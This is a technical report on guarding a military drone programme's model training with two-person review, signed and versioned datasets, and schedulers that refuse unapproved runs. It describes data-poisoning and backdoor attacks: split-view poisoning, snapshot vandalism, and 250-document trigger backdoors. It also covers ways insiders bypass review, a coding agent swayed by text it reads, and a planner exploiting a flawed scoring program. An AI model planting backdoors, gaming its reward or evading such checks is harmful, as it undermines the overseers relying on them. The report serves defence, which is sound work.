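According to the requirements page, reviews should cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code, so reviewers can skip details such as variable names. Reviewers of training code need to read "security-relevant" broadly. A filter that drops every image of one type of vehicle could leave the drone unable to recognise that vehicle, even though the filter doesn't expose a password or open a network connection.

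### Continuity and the summary attestation

A change added while review is briefly turned off can stay in the code for years. SLSA therefore requires organisations to track "control continuity", the unbroken use of a control from a specific starting revision. If an administrator turns off review, adds a commit and turns review back on, the organisation can claim continuous review only from the next commit.

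The organisation makes no claim about revisions made before the starting point. If the drone programme switches on review today for a six-year-old repository, its next training run will still use mostly old code. Before the programme relies on the new rule, two people should probably do a one-time review of the old code that the run depends on.

The source control system issues a summary attestation so that a later gate can check all this without repeating the review. The attestation identifies the repository and the commit, gives the source level that the commit met, and should also list the branches that pointed to the commit. A gate for training runs can check the signature, match the commit to the code about to run, and confirm the level. It can also check the branch, which, according to SLSA, prevents confusion between a release branch and an experimental one.

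However, the level field in this attestation only permits values up to Level 3, although the track has a Level 4. This looks like an oversight. A gate that needs evidence of two-person review could instead check for a property that the organisation defines itself, which the format allows if the name starts with "ORG_SOURCE_". The attestation also doesn't record how long review has been continuously in force, so a gate can't check this from the summary alone. The page lists this as a possible future addition.

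The whole arrangement also depends on the forge, because the same service keeps the history, applies the review rule and usually signs the summary.

### Checking approvals without trusting the forge

Yelgundhalli and colleagues point out that one privileged user on a forge can suspend the review rules alone. The administrator who could edit the drone programme's policy file had similar power. An attacker who controls the server can bypass the rules without suspending them. In the PHP project, attackers compromised the server that held the source code and added two malicious commits under the names of two maintainers.

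Signed commits solve only part of the problem, because Git does not sign branches. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) explains that a hostile server can move a branch back to an earlier commit, and everyone who downloads it will still see a valid signature. In the drone programme, this could restore a version of the data filter with a known fault.

The open-source tool gittuf addresses both problems by storing the approval rules, the approvals and a signed log of branch movements inside the repository. Each log entry is chained to the one before it by a digest, so other users can detect it if someone removes or reorders entries. Suppose that Alice, Bob and Carol may approve changes to main, and the threshold is two. Bob's change goes through in three steps:

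1. Alice reviews the change and signs an approval. It names the branch, the commit that the branch points to now, and a digest of all the files as they should be afterwards.
2. Bob moves the branch to the new version and signs a log entry for the move.
3. Anyone who downloads the code checks the entry against the rules in force at the time. Their software confirms that the files match Alice's approval and that Alice and Bob are two different authorised signers.

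Alice's approval specifies the current commit, so nobody can reuse it later to return the branch to an old state. She signs a digest of the files because the new commit's identifier depends on details she can't know in advance, such as its creation time. Her approval is a separate record because only one person can "meaningfully" sign a Git commit, as LWN reported from a talk by Yelgundhalli. The gittuf software identifies people by their signing keys because anyone can put a false name or email address in a commit, according to its design document.

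If the check fails, one honest user with write access can revoke the bad entry and every later entry on that branch, then restore the last valid version. But by then the bad change has already reached the server, and a training job may have started with it. For gittuf to prevent this, the cluster itself has to run the check before loading the code and refuse to start the job if the check fails.

Yelgundhalli and colleagues measured the overhead on two busy repositories, Git's own and that of Kubernetes, a system for managing computer clusters. The extra records increased storage by between 0.7% and 3.6%. When the rules covered only branches, checking 1,000 pushes (uploads of new commits) took 1.5 seconds for Git and 22 seconds for Kubernetes. Adding 30 rules for separate folders increased the Kubernetes time to almost seven minutes, or about 0.4 seconds per push. A cluster that checks only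 what has changed since its last run would usually wait for seconds, a negligible delay for a training run of several days.

The evidence on security is weaker. Yelgundhalli and colleagues reviewed seven past attacks on source code, including the one on PHP, and concluded that gittuf could protect against all of them. This is an argument by the tool's designers about past attacks, not a test against someone trying to defeat it. They report use in several open-source projects and a pilot at Bloomberg, but leave the lessons from the pilot to later work.

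The tool also has gaps that matter for training. It meets all of its security goals only if every developer uses it, because a push made without it leaves no log entry. The paper excludes attacks in which the server keeps serving old code, on the grounds that developers talk to one another and would soon notice. That safeguard doesn't cover a cluster that downloads code automatically at night, so the signed record for the training run should name the exact commit, and the cluster will then refuse an older one. The paper's design also uses Git identifiers based on SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers have produced two different files with the same digest. Adding a SHA-256 digest of the code to the record would be an easy precaution.

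### Binary Authorization for Borg

Review of stored code doesn't help if an engineer can run different code on the cluster. Google addresses this with Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), a check inside Borg, the system that starts and manages jobs on its machines. Google (2019) described BAB's main purpose as limiting a malicious insider's ability to run an unauthorised job that could access user data.

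Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes a process in which at least one engineer other than the author reviews most code. An isolated build system then compiles the code and signs a record of the sources it used and the digests of the resulting files. When somebody submits a job, Borg checks it against the policy for the service that the job will run as. If the job fails this check, Borg won't start it, even if the submitter has permission to start jobs.

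The default policy covers configuration as well as code. Employees can't change the settings in a launch command, or the policy itself, without review. Reviewing launch settings would be valuable for training because a single setting can replace the approved dataset.

BAB keeps checking jobs at least once a day after they start. If a job no longer meets its policy, BAB notifies the owners and leaves it to them to act. For a three-week training run, the drone programme might want a stricter response, such as pausing the job until two approvers decide what to do.

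One developer can bypass the check in an emergency by setting a flag and giving a reason. BAB then records a snapshot of the code and alerts both Google's central security team and the team that owns the service. These measures make misuse easy to notice, but one person can still run unreviewed code. Some services may also opt out of the check with a justification, and development jobs without access to sensitive data run with fewer controls. The drone programme should be careful about relaxing controls based on data sensitivity. Winter footage of empty roads may not be sensitive, but a job that trains on it can still produce the weights that guide the fleet.

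Google says that the iterative development of machine-learning code is not well suited to human review before deployment. In such cases it uses "alternative controls", which the document does not describe.

Google's difficulty is understandable, because a researcher may try twenty small changes in a day and discard nineteen, and a colleague who had to approve each one would do little else. But a programme doesn't need to review every experiment to protect a release. It can let researchers run unreviewed code on a separate cluster whose weights can never go to the fleet. Once they have settled on a method, two people review the final code and the main cluster trains the model again from approved inputs. This requires a second training run, which seems acceptable for a small drone model but could be very expensive for a large language model.

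Google first ran its policies in a monitoring mode that recorded violations without blocking anything. A training programme could do the same for a few weeks to find out which legitimate jobs the gate would have stopped. It should set a date for turning on enforcement, because the gate won't block any unapproved jobs until then.

### Robots, deleted history and administrators

Level 4 lets an organisation permanently exempt what SLSA calls trusted robots from two-person review. These are automated programs that the organisation authorises to act in explicitly defined situations. One of SLSA's examples is Dependabot, which updates a project's outside libraries.

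The definition also requires that no single person be able to influence the robot's identity or code. Otherwise an engineer who couldn't change the training code alone could change the robot and have it change the training code. As an example of evidence that this condition is met, SLSA suggests a signed record that the robot was built from source code at Level 4 or above.

SLSA's list of threats is stricter. In one example, an attacker compromises a robot that is allowed to submit a generated file without review, and SLSA recommends ignoring the robot and requiring two people anyway. In another, a project exempts documentation from review and defines it as any file ending in ".md", so the attacker submits a harmful program named "help.md". A training programme could make the same mistake by exempting configuration files on the grounds that they only contain settings.

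SLSA's rules for deleting history might also let a dishonest administrator remove evidence without a visible break in the record. Organisations sometimes have to remove material from a repository for legal or privacy reasons, for instance footage that shows identifiable people. SLSA permits this and exempts such deletions from its continuity requirement. It recommends, but does not require, that an administrator and at least one other trusted person approve each deletion, and the log of the deletion may stay private.

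Deletion causes a practical problem even when everyone is honest. Each Git commit's identifier depends on the commits before it, so removing an old commit changes the identifiers of all those that follow. The signed record of last year's training run would then refer to a commit that no longer exists in the repository. If the law allows it, the drone programme could keep the original history in a sealed archive that two people must open together.

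At its top level, version 0.1 required a second administrator's approval to override the guarantees, and an SLSA draft required the same for deleting history. The source requirements in version 1.2 don't include such a general rule. A repository could apparently reach Level 4 even if one administrator can turn off review, as long as the break in continuity is recorded. Because that administrator can remove the review requirement alone, the effective quorum is one, so a military programme should add its own requirement for a second administrator's approval.

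### Code written by AI

Two-person review developed when people wrote nearly all code. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) says that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This self-reported figure does not measure how many people reviewed the code.

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI agent cannot supply either of the two approvals. If an agent submits code under its own identity, two trusted people must review it, because SLSA accepts a single approval only when the proposer is trusted. If an engineer submits the agent's code under her name, she counts as the first person and needs only one reviewer, even though the rule does not require her to have read the code.

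The rule assumes that the author knows roughly what the code does and that the reviewer provides a second look. That holds for a hundred lines written by hand, but when an agent writes the code, the reviewer may be the first human to read it. The drone programme could address this by requiring two reviewers for any change written mainly by an agent, whoever submits it. To identify such changes, it would have to either trust engineers to declare them or record which tools they used.

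Reading everything twice is a lot of work. Suppose that each engineer on a team writes 100 lines a day and reviews 100 lines by a colleague. If agents raise the output to 500 lines per engineer and two people must read every line, each engineer has to read 1,000 lines a day, which is ten times the review for five times the output. With that much to read, people will probably start approving code that they have only skimmed.

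A coding agent is a poor fit for the definition of a trusted robot, a category an organisation could use to exempt it from review. A robot that copies files between repositories does the same thing every time, whereas a coding agent follows instructions that one engineer can write. Text that the agent reads while working may also influence it. SLSA's early draft *Source requirements* listed the guidance on trusted robots as unfinished, and version 1.2 still gives only import and migration bots and Dependabot as examples.

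An AI agent can still help with review, for example by pointing out that a change to the data filter removes 4% of the images, nearly all of which show one type of vehicle. But if both human reviewers rely on the same agent's summary, one error or manipulation can mislead them both, much as one false display misled the signers at Bybit. It would be safer for at least one of them to read the changed lines without the agent's help, and for the programme to reserve this independent reading for the code that most affects the model.

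### Which training code review can cover

Most of the code in the drone update can go through ordinary two-person review. The harder cases are those where the cluster runs something different from the file people reviewed.

| Part of the pipeline | What a bad change could do | Can two-person review cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training script | Save the wrong version of the model or skip a safety test | Yes |
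| Data filter | Remove every image of one vehicle type | Yes, especially if reviewers also see which images it removes |
| Reward code, which scores the model's behaviour during some kinds of training | Give high scores to dangerous behaviour | Yes, though small changes in a formula are easy to miss |
| Configuration file | Point the run at another dataset or checkpoint | Yes, if the run takes its settings only from this file |
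| Interactive notebook | Use a value that appears nowhere in the saved file | Poorly |
| Settings typed at launch | Override the reviewed configuration | Only if the gate refuses them |
| Outside libraries | Alter the training from inside software that the team did not write | Partly |

Notebooks are popular for research because they combine code, notes and results in one document and let the user run the pieces in any order. An engineer might set a value, run the training step and then delete the line that set the value. Her colleague would then review a file that can't reproduce the result. For a release, the team should turn the notebook into an ordinary script and have the cluster run it from the beginning.

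Settings outside the repository cause a similar problem. A program may read a dataset's location from the launch command, an environment variable or a file in the engineer's home directory. Google requires configuration to go through the same review as code, which deals with the launch command. To exclude the other two sources, the job can start in a clean environment with only the approved files and settings.

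Outside libraries are the largest gap. Google acknowledges that it often lacks the same review controls over every change that external developers make to the code it imports. SLSA rates a program independently of the libraries it uses, so a training script at Level 4 can load a library that nobody has reviewed. The project was still developing a separate track for dependencies when it released version 1.2. In the event-stream case, one of SLSA's listed examples, an attacker who controlled a small library published a malicious version without a matching change to the public source code.

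The drone programme can reduce this risk by keeping its own copy of each library, listing the digests in the reviewed configuration and requiring two approvals for every upgrade. It should not give Dependabot the permanent exemption that SLSA allows, because new versions could then enter the training code without human approval. Nobody will read a whole deep-learning framework before each upgrade, so the two approvals mainly establish that the team chose this version. The digest shows that nobody has replaced it since.

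## Signed and versioned datasets

When two approvers sign a dataset, they fix exactly which images and labels a training run may use. They can only partly judge whether those images and labels are any good, because they can't review ten terabytes of drone footage as they would a forty-line change to the training code.

### One digest for the whole dataset

Engineers usually split a large dataset into many files, called shards, so that several machines can read it at once. Suppose the drone footage fills four shards, with the old footage in shards 1 and 2 and the new winter footage in shards 3 and 4. Each record consists of an image and its label, so a shard's digest covers both.

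A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle described in 1979, combines the digests of the shards in pairs until only one is left. Let H be the hash function, and let a ‖ b mean a followed by b:

h₁ = H(shard 1), and likewise for h₂, h₃ and h₄

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

Two approvers each sign an approval record that contains the root. A training run's manifest can then cite the whole dataset by its root.

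Now suppose that someone opens shard 3 and changes one label from "ambulance" to "truck".

| Digest | What it depends on | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Shard 1 | Same |
| h₂ | Shard 2 | Same |
| h₃ | Shard 3 | Different |
| h₄ | Shard 4 | Same |
| h₁₂ | Shards 1 and 2 | Same |
| h₃₄ | Shards 3 and 4 | Different |
| Root | All four shards | Different |

The gate recomputes the tree from the files, gets a root that nobody has signed, and refuses to use the dataset.

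A machine that loads only shard 3 can check it without reading the others. It hashes shard 3, takes h₄ and h₁₂ from a stored copy of the tree, computes h₃₄ and the root, and compares the result with the signed root. The stored copy needs no special protection, because a wrong value in it would produce a wrong root. With 10,000 shards of one gigabyte each, the machine needs 14 digests from the tree, which total 448 bytes.

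That saving is modest. A plain list of 10,000 digests takes only 320 kilobytes, so the drone programme could just as well sign a flat manifest. The tree is more useful for comparing versions. Software can start at the old and new roots, follow only the branches that differ, and find one altered shard among 10,000 in 14 steps. The approvers can then look at the changed records instead of the whole dataset. For this to work, engineers have to add new footage as new shards. If they repack all the records each time, nearly every shard changes and the comparison is useless.

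The software should also put one marker byte in front of a shard before hashing it, and a different one in front of a pair of digests. Without the markers, an attacker could make one file that contains h₁ followed by h₂ and another that contains h₃ followed by h₄. This fake dataset of two tiny files would have the approved root.

### Datasets made of web addresses

Maintainers of many large public image datasets publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images themselves, to avoid problems with storage, privacy and copyright. Each user then downloads the images from those addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack called split-view poisoning, in which the attacker waits for a listed website's domain name to expire, buys it and puts different images at the old addresses. Anyone who downloads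 the dataset after that gets images the maintainer never saw when compiling the list.

In 2023, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million, by buying expired domains for at most $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues bought some of these domains and logged the requests to find out whether anyone still downloaded such datasets. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they never served an image. In a separate test on their own machines, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image model on the result. The model misclassified the targeted picture 60% of the time. They looked for signs that a real attacker had already poisoned a dataset this way and found none.

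Signing the list would not have stopped the attack. The maintainers of LAION-5B, a larger dataset of the same kind, had published hashes, but these covered only the text of each address and caption, so the attack would have worked even if two approvers had signed them. The digest has to cover the image itself, so that a downloader can discard any image that no longer matches. The maintainers of six datasets added SHA-256 digests of their images after Carlini and colleagues warned them.

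Published digests protect a dataset's users only if the download software checks them. Two older face datasets already had digests, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one script verified them. The others fail Anderson's second requirement, that the check must always run.

Strict checking can also reject harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 images of Conceptual Captions 3M with a fresh download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still had the same digest. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for benign reasons, such as resizing, yet a strict downloader would discard them all. A looser "perceptual" hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but attackers can craft images that fool it. The drone programme can avoid both problems by keeping and signing its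 own copy of every file.

Even then, the digest only shows that the data have not changed since somebody computed it. Wikipedia, for example, publishes snapshots of its articles on a predictable schedule. An attacker who vandalises an article minutes before the snapshot can get false text into the permanent copy, even if an editor soon removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could affect 6.5% of English articles. One defence is to delay the snapshot while editors finish their corrections. A dataset team could likewise wait a few days between the last upload of footage and the signing.

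### Checking again at every load

A storage administrator could replace a shard after the approvers have signed. A check at the start of the run catches only replacements made before then, but training often reads the dataset several times over days or weeks, and machines may keep temporary copies on local disks. The loading program should therefore check each shard's hash every time it reads the shard, and pass those same bytes from memory to the training process.

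In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) likewise argue that users should ideally verify datasets and models before every use. They cite the ByteDance case as an insider attack that such checks would address. The example fits poorly if the intern froze his colleague's jobs, as he says, because digests would not have stopped him. The checks would still address tampering by anyone who can write to the storage.

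The main objection to constant checking is that it slows training down. A CPU hashes a file from beginning to end, which Gan and Ghodsi report took up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Some systems also send data straight from storage to the GPU, bypassing the CPU. Gan and Ghodsi's software library, Sentry, hashes the data on the GPU instead.

For models, Sentry builds a Merkle tree over the weights in GPU memory. Its fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU, depending on the model and the hash function. In the drone update, this would suit the base checkpoint, which the cluster has to load before training starts.

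Datasets are harder because training programs shuffle them. The GPU receives small random groups of records, called batches, in an order unrelated to the shards. Sentry therefore uses a lattice hash, which adds digests together:

D = h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(xₖ),

where each digest is a row of 32 numbers, the software adds the rows column by column, and it drops anything above 16 bits. Addition gives the same total in any order. Sentry keeps a running total as the batches arrive, with a separate one for each supplier of data, and after the last batch it compares each total with the one that the supplier signed.

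Sentry reports an altered record only at the end of the pass, after the model has trained on the data, and the total doesn't show which record is wrong. A programme that uses this method should treat every checkpoint from the pass as unapproved until the totals match. A loader that checks each shard against a Merkle tree can refuse a bad shard before the model trains on any of it.

Gan and Ghodsi tested the data checks on a workstation GPU, an NVIDIA RTX A6000, with two public datasets: CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training images, and Hellaswag, from which they used about 40,000 text samples. They compared Sentry with hashing on a 64-core processor. With 32 records per batch, the checks took up the following share of the time needed to load and prepare the data:

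| Dataset | Sentry, on the GPU | Main processor |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (images) | 13% | 41% |
| Hellaswag (text) | 5% | 76% |

These are shares of the data pipeline's time, so they don't show how much longer a whole training run would take. If the GPU spends most of its time on the training computation, the delay could be much smaller. The datasets are also tiny. CIFAR10's training images total about 150 megabytes, whereas the drone programme has ten terabytes of data.

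Hashing a dataset may not require a GPU. If one processor core hashes half a gigabyte per second, it would take five and a half hours to hash ten terabytes. With 64 cores working on separate shards, the job would take about five minutes, if the storage could keep up. Sentry makes more sense where data bypass the main processor or come from many suppliers.

A cryptographer should confirm that Sentry's lattice hash, which uses 32 numbers of 16 bits each, is secure enough before a military programme relies on it. An attacker who can alter thousands of records can search for a combination whose digests add up to the approved total, which is easier than forging one SHA-256 digest. Sentry also assumes that the suppliers who sign and the machine that runs the check are secure, so it doesn't protect against a dishonest supplier.

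### Formats and official guidance

A programme can sign its datasets using an existing standard for signing models, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signed manifest that can list datasets alongside weights and configuration files. The signature is in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the data.

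Dataset support is still new. Two months before the specification appeared, Google (2025) described signed datasets as a future goal for the project. Maruseac and colleagues still listed details of a model's training data among the information they hoped to add later. The standard accepts many kinds of key, including self-signed certificates, so the gate needs its own list of approvers. Fields for custom notes were not yet ready, so the action, context and expiry time would have to go into a separate approval record that includes the manifest's digest.

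Content Credentials, another format, was developed by the industry group C2PA to record where media files came from. According to C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a dataset in a single file can have one credential that holds its digest. If the data are spread over many files, a top-level credential lists them all, and each image may also carry its own credential. A camera that signs its images could thus give approvers evidence of where the images came from before they reached the programme.

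The main government advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its intended readers include defence contractors and owners of national security systems. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages these groups to review it, so the advice is not binding.

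The NSA guidance recommends that organisations sign the original dataset and that whoever changes the data sign each revision, using signature methods that should withstand quantum computers. If an engineer permanently crops or resizes an image, the database should store the result as a new entry and document the change. Where feasible, the database should only allow additions, so that nobody can alter earlier entries unnoticed. The guidance does allow organisations to delete material that is no longer relevant. In that case, the programme can keep the digests of the old version, which show that it existed but can't be used to rebuild it.

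Each time a training run opens the database, the software should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, the organisation should abort the training and audit the entire database. This check is close to a gate, but it happens when the run opens the database, so it might miss a later change to a temporary copy.

The guidance does not require dual control. One person signs each revision, and the permanent record is meant to stop any single party from manipulating the data "undetectably". An engineer who relabels every ambulance as a truck and signs the revision has complied with the guidance. Investigators could identify her later, but the drone programme wants a second person to sign before the cluster accepts her version.

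### What 250 documents can do

A dataset may contain poison, meaning records that an attacker planted to change the model's behaviour, even if the digests match and both signatures are valid. In that case, the approvers have signed for the poison as well. One common aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Ordinary tests will probably miss it because testers don't know the trigger.

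*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that the model would learn to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

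The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

So small a number is very hard to find by sampling. Suppose that the drone dataset has 10 million records, 250 of them poisoned, and that an approver inspects 1,000 at random. The chance that she sees even one poisoned record is

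1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5%.

A reviewer would have to inspect about 28,000 records for an even chance of seeing a poisoned one. She would also have to recognise it, which is easy if it is a page of gibberish but much harder if it is an image of a truck with an unusual sticker and a plausible label.

Because the drone update continues from an existing model, it resembles fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. This casts doubt on the NSA guidance's suggestion to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples. Clean data did help somewhat when it came after the poison. In a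 separate test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone.

The backdoors in the study produced gibberish or a change of language, which are easy behaviours to teach, so the study does not show that 250 records could sabotage a drone. Anthropic itself describes the result as limited to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a finished product. They also worked only with language models, and a backdoor that hides one type of vehicle from a vision model might need more or fewer records. Still, the approvers should not assume that a large dataset will dilute poisoned records enough to make them harmless.

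Approvers can do more about the sources. Each unit that supplies footage could sign its own shards, and the approvers could ask who collected them, who labelled them and whether anyone else handled them. A second person could label a sample of each unit's images without seeing the first labels. The NSA guidance also recommends software that looks for statistically unusual records before training. These checks won't catch every planted record, but an attacker would have to get past more people. If one unit's footage later turns out to be bad, the signed manifests show which training runs used it.

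### Data that do not exist yet

Some training data appear only while the run is under way, so the approvers have no digest to sign beforehand. Streamed data, such as new footage from drones in the field, are the easiest to handle. The programme can collect a day's footage, close it into a shard, check it and have two people sign the new root before the model trains on it. The model then learns from yesterday's footage instead of today's, which should rarely matter. The delay also gives the programme time to notice a suspicious upload.

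Human feedback is harder because there is more of it and each piece is a matter of judgement. Suppose operators pick the better of two routes planned by the drone's software, and the software trains on thousands of these choices. The NSA guidance recommends signing feedback data and handling new data and user feedback to the same standard as the original training data. An operator's signature shows who made a choice but not whether it was honest. The programme could give some pairs of routes to two operators and investigate frequent disagreements.

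It could also cap how many choices any one operator may contribute. If Souly and colleagues' finding carries over, the cap should be a fixed number, because a fixed percentage would let each operator contribute more bad choices as the dataset grows. With a cap of 50, an attacker who needed 250 bad choices would have to control five operators. But nobody knows the right number for this task, and the cap fails if one person can open several accounts.

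Reinforcement learning is the hardest case because the model generates its own training data. The model attempts a task, a scoring program grades the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The adjusted model then produces the next batch of attempts, so a digest of the data can't exist before the run. The run may also produce millions of attempts.

The fallback is to approve the generator, its settings and its limits. If the drone programme trained its route planner this way in a simulator, the process could run as follows:

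1. Two approvers sign a record with the digests of the starting checkpoint, the simulator, the scoring program and the list of practice missions. The record also fixes the settings, such as how much randomness the planner may use, and the limits, for instance two million attempts over ten days.
2. The generating program writes each batch of attempts to a log that only allows additions. It records the digest of the batch and of the checkpoint that produced it.
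3. The training program accepts batches only from this log and checks each digest before use.
4. The job pauses after every 200,000 attempts. Two approvers look at a sample and at the trend in the scores, and sign for the next instalment.
5. The job stops when it reaches a limit, and only a new approval can extend it.

The log prevents an engineer from slipping extra data into the run, as long as she can't write to the log or copy its signing key. The limits restrict how far an unwatched run can go. Shorter instalments give the approvers more control but cause more interruptions.

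Approving a generator is weaker than approving a dataset, because the approvers haven't seen the data they are consenting to. If the scoring program has a flaw, the planner may learn to exploit it even if every digest matches and every limit holds. A backdoor in the starting checkpoint could also influence the attempts that the model then trains on.

### Tracking all of the training data

The programme now has signed shards, daily additions, operators' choices and logs of generated data. An attacker needs only one route into the training run that these records don't cover. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes that AI companies keep a tamper-proof record of all the data that go into a model. Forethought is most concerned about "secret loyalties", in which an attacker trains a highly capable future model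 to secretly serve a person or goal.

The proposal compares three levels of security:

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the finished model for hidden behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prevent anyone from swapping the deployed model for another | Yes | Yes | No |
| Track all training data in a tamper-proof way | Yes | No | No |

Forethought suspects that leading AI companies are at Plan C. Under Plan B, investigators can examine only the finished model, and they must search for a trigger that could be almost any phrase. Under Plan A, they also have every record that shaped the model, so they can filter out suspicious data before training and use the saved data to guide their tests afterwards. Forethought expects Plan B to be insufficient eventually and considers it at most a temporary measure.

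The argument seems sound within its scope, but no experiments support it yet. Forethought calls the piece a rough research note and proposes testing the idea through contests between attackers and defenders. It also acknowledges that poisoned data might pass the filters and enter the tracked data, particularly if the attacker can practise against the filters. It advises special caution with data generated midway through training, since someone with access to the partly trained model might use it to craft harmful data that look innocent. Forethought suggests that the company add data from this stage to the run only after tracking and vetting their source.

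Forethought also suggests that companies could keep the details of their filters secret from most staff. This would make it harder for an insider to practise evading them, but it can conflict with two-person review, because if only one engineer knows how a filter works, she can weaken it alone. The drone programme could restrict the details to three or four people, require two of them to approve every change, and bar all of them from supplying training data.

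## Schedulers that refuse unapproved training runs

By this point, two people have approved the training code and two have approved the data, but nobody has approved a particular run. An engineer could still combine the approved code with an old dataset, start from the wrong checkpoint or train for ten times as long as planned.

On most clusters, engineers submit jobs to a scheduler, a program that decides which machines run each job and when. The scheduler is a good place to check for approval because ordinary users usually can't reach the GPUs any other way. Google's Binary Authorization for Borg checks each job's code and configuration at this stage. For training runs, the check must also cover the data and starting weights, and it must check all four together.

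### The signed job manifest

The approvers need one document that describes the whole run. For the drone update, a job manifest could have these fields:

| Field | Entry for the drone update | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Commit and SHA-256 digest of the training code | The run uses an unreviewed version |
| Container image | Digest of the packaged libraries and system files | Someone swaps a library |
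| Dataset | Merkle root of the footage and labels | The run reads altered labels |
| Base checkpoint | Digest of the current model's checkpoint | Training continues from a model with a backdoor |
| Hyperparameters | Learning rate, batch size, number of passes through the data | A very high learning rate wipes out what the model had learned |
| Compute limit | 64 GPUs, 8,000 GPU-hours in total | The run continues long after its planned end |
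| Output location | One folder that only this run can write to | Someone mixes up the weights of two runs |
| Expiry | Start within 24 hours, finish within 14 days | Someone uses the approval next year |

A container image packages a program with everything it needs to run. Engineers usually refer to an image by a tag such as "trainer:latest", but whoever controls the image store can attach that tag to a different image, so the manifest has to use the image's digest instead.

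Hyperparameters are the settings an engineer chooses before training. Approvers should see them in plain text, with any changes since the last approved run marked. The manifest also needs a unique run number, so that one approval can't start two runs.

### From submission to completion

With such a manifest, the drone update would go through five steps:

1. Submission. The engineer's software computes the digests and sends the manifest to the approvers. Once two of them have signed, she submits the job with the manifest and both approval records.
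2. Admission. The gate counts the signatures and compares the job request with the manifest field by field. A request for 128 GPUs fails even if everything else matches. So does a request with an extra setting that the manifest doesn't list.
3. Start-up on each node. A node is one machine in the cluster. A small program on every node verifies the signatures again, using its own copy of the approvers' public keys. It then recomputes the digests of the code, container image and checkpoint.
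4. Training. The loading program checks each shard of data as it reads it, and a timer stops the job at the compute limit.
5. Completion. The gate withdraws the job's access to the data and the output folder, records the digest of the finished weights and marks the manifest as used.

The nodes should check the signatures again after admission, because an attacker who controlled the scheduler could otherwise send them a job that was never admitted. If even one node fails its check, the whole run should wait, because the nodes combine their weight updates throughout training and one node with altered code can affect the entire model.

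### Building the gate from existing software

Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for managing clusters, supports the admission check. Every ordinary request to start a job goes through a central program called the API server. The cluster's owner can register a webhook, a separate program that the API server calls before it accepts a request and that can refuse the job. A training cluster should be configured to refuse the job if the webhook doesn't respond. Kubernetes gives the webhook at most 30 seconds, which is enough time to verify existing signatures but not for two people to read a manifest.

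Kueue, an add-on that queues jobs for Kubernetes, can wait much longer. It keeps a job suspended until there is room on the cluster and the job has passed every admission check the owner has configured. One of these checks could require a quorum. However, Kueue normally reserves the job's share of the cluster first, so 64 GPUs might sit idle while the job waits for approval. Collecting the signatures before submission and using the admission check only to confirm them would waste less GPU time. By default, Kueue doesn't manage jobs that don't name a queue. The webhook has to reject those jobs, or an engineer could avoid the check by leaving out one line.

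Kyverno, a policy tool for Kubernetes, can already require a container image to have valid signatures from a minimum number of listed keys, such as two of five. This covers only the container image, which is one row of the manifest.

Slurm, a scheduler common on scientific clusters, supports submission plug-ins that inspect each job and can refuse it. Slurm also calls the plug-in when a user tries to change an existing job. The plug-in runs inside Slurm's central controller, where a slow check delays everyone's jobs, so it shouldn't compute the digests of large files. That work fits better in the prolog, a script that Slurm runs on each node before a job. If the prolog fails, Slurm by default takes the node out of service, so a badly written check could idle healthy machines.

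| Task | What existing software provides | What the programme must write |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a job | Kubernetes webhooks, Slurm submission plug-ins | The comparison of the request with the manifest |
| Hold a job | Kueue admission checks | The program that reports whether the approvals are valid |
| Count signatures | Kyverno, for container images | A count for the whole manifest that treats two keys of one person as one |
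| Check each node | Slurm's prolog, or Kubernetes start-up containers | The digest checks and the list of approvers on each node |
| Limit the run | Time limits for a single job | A running total across restarts |

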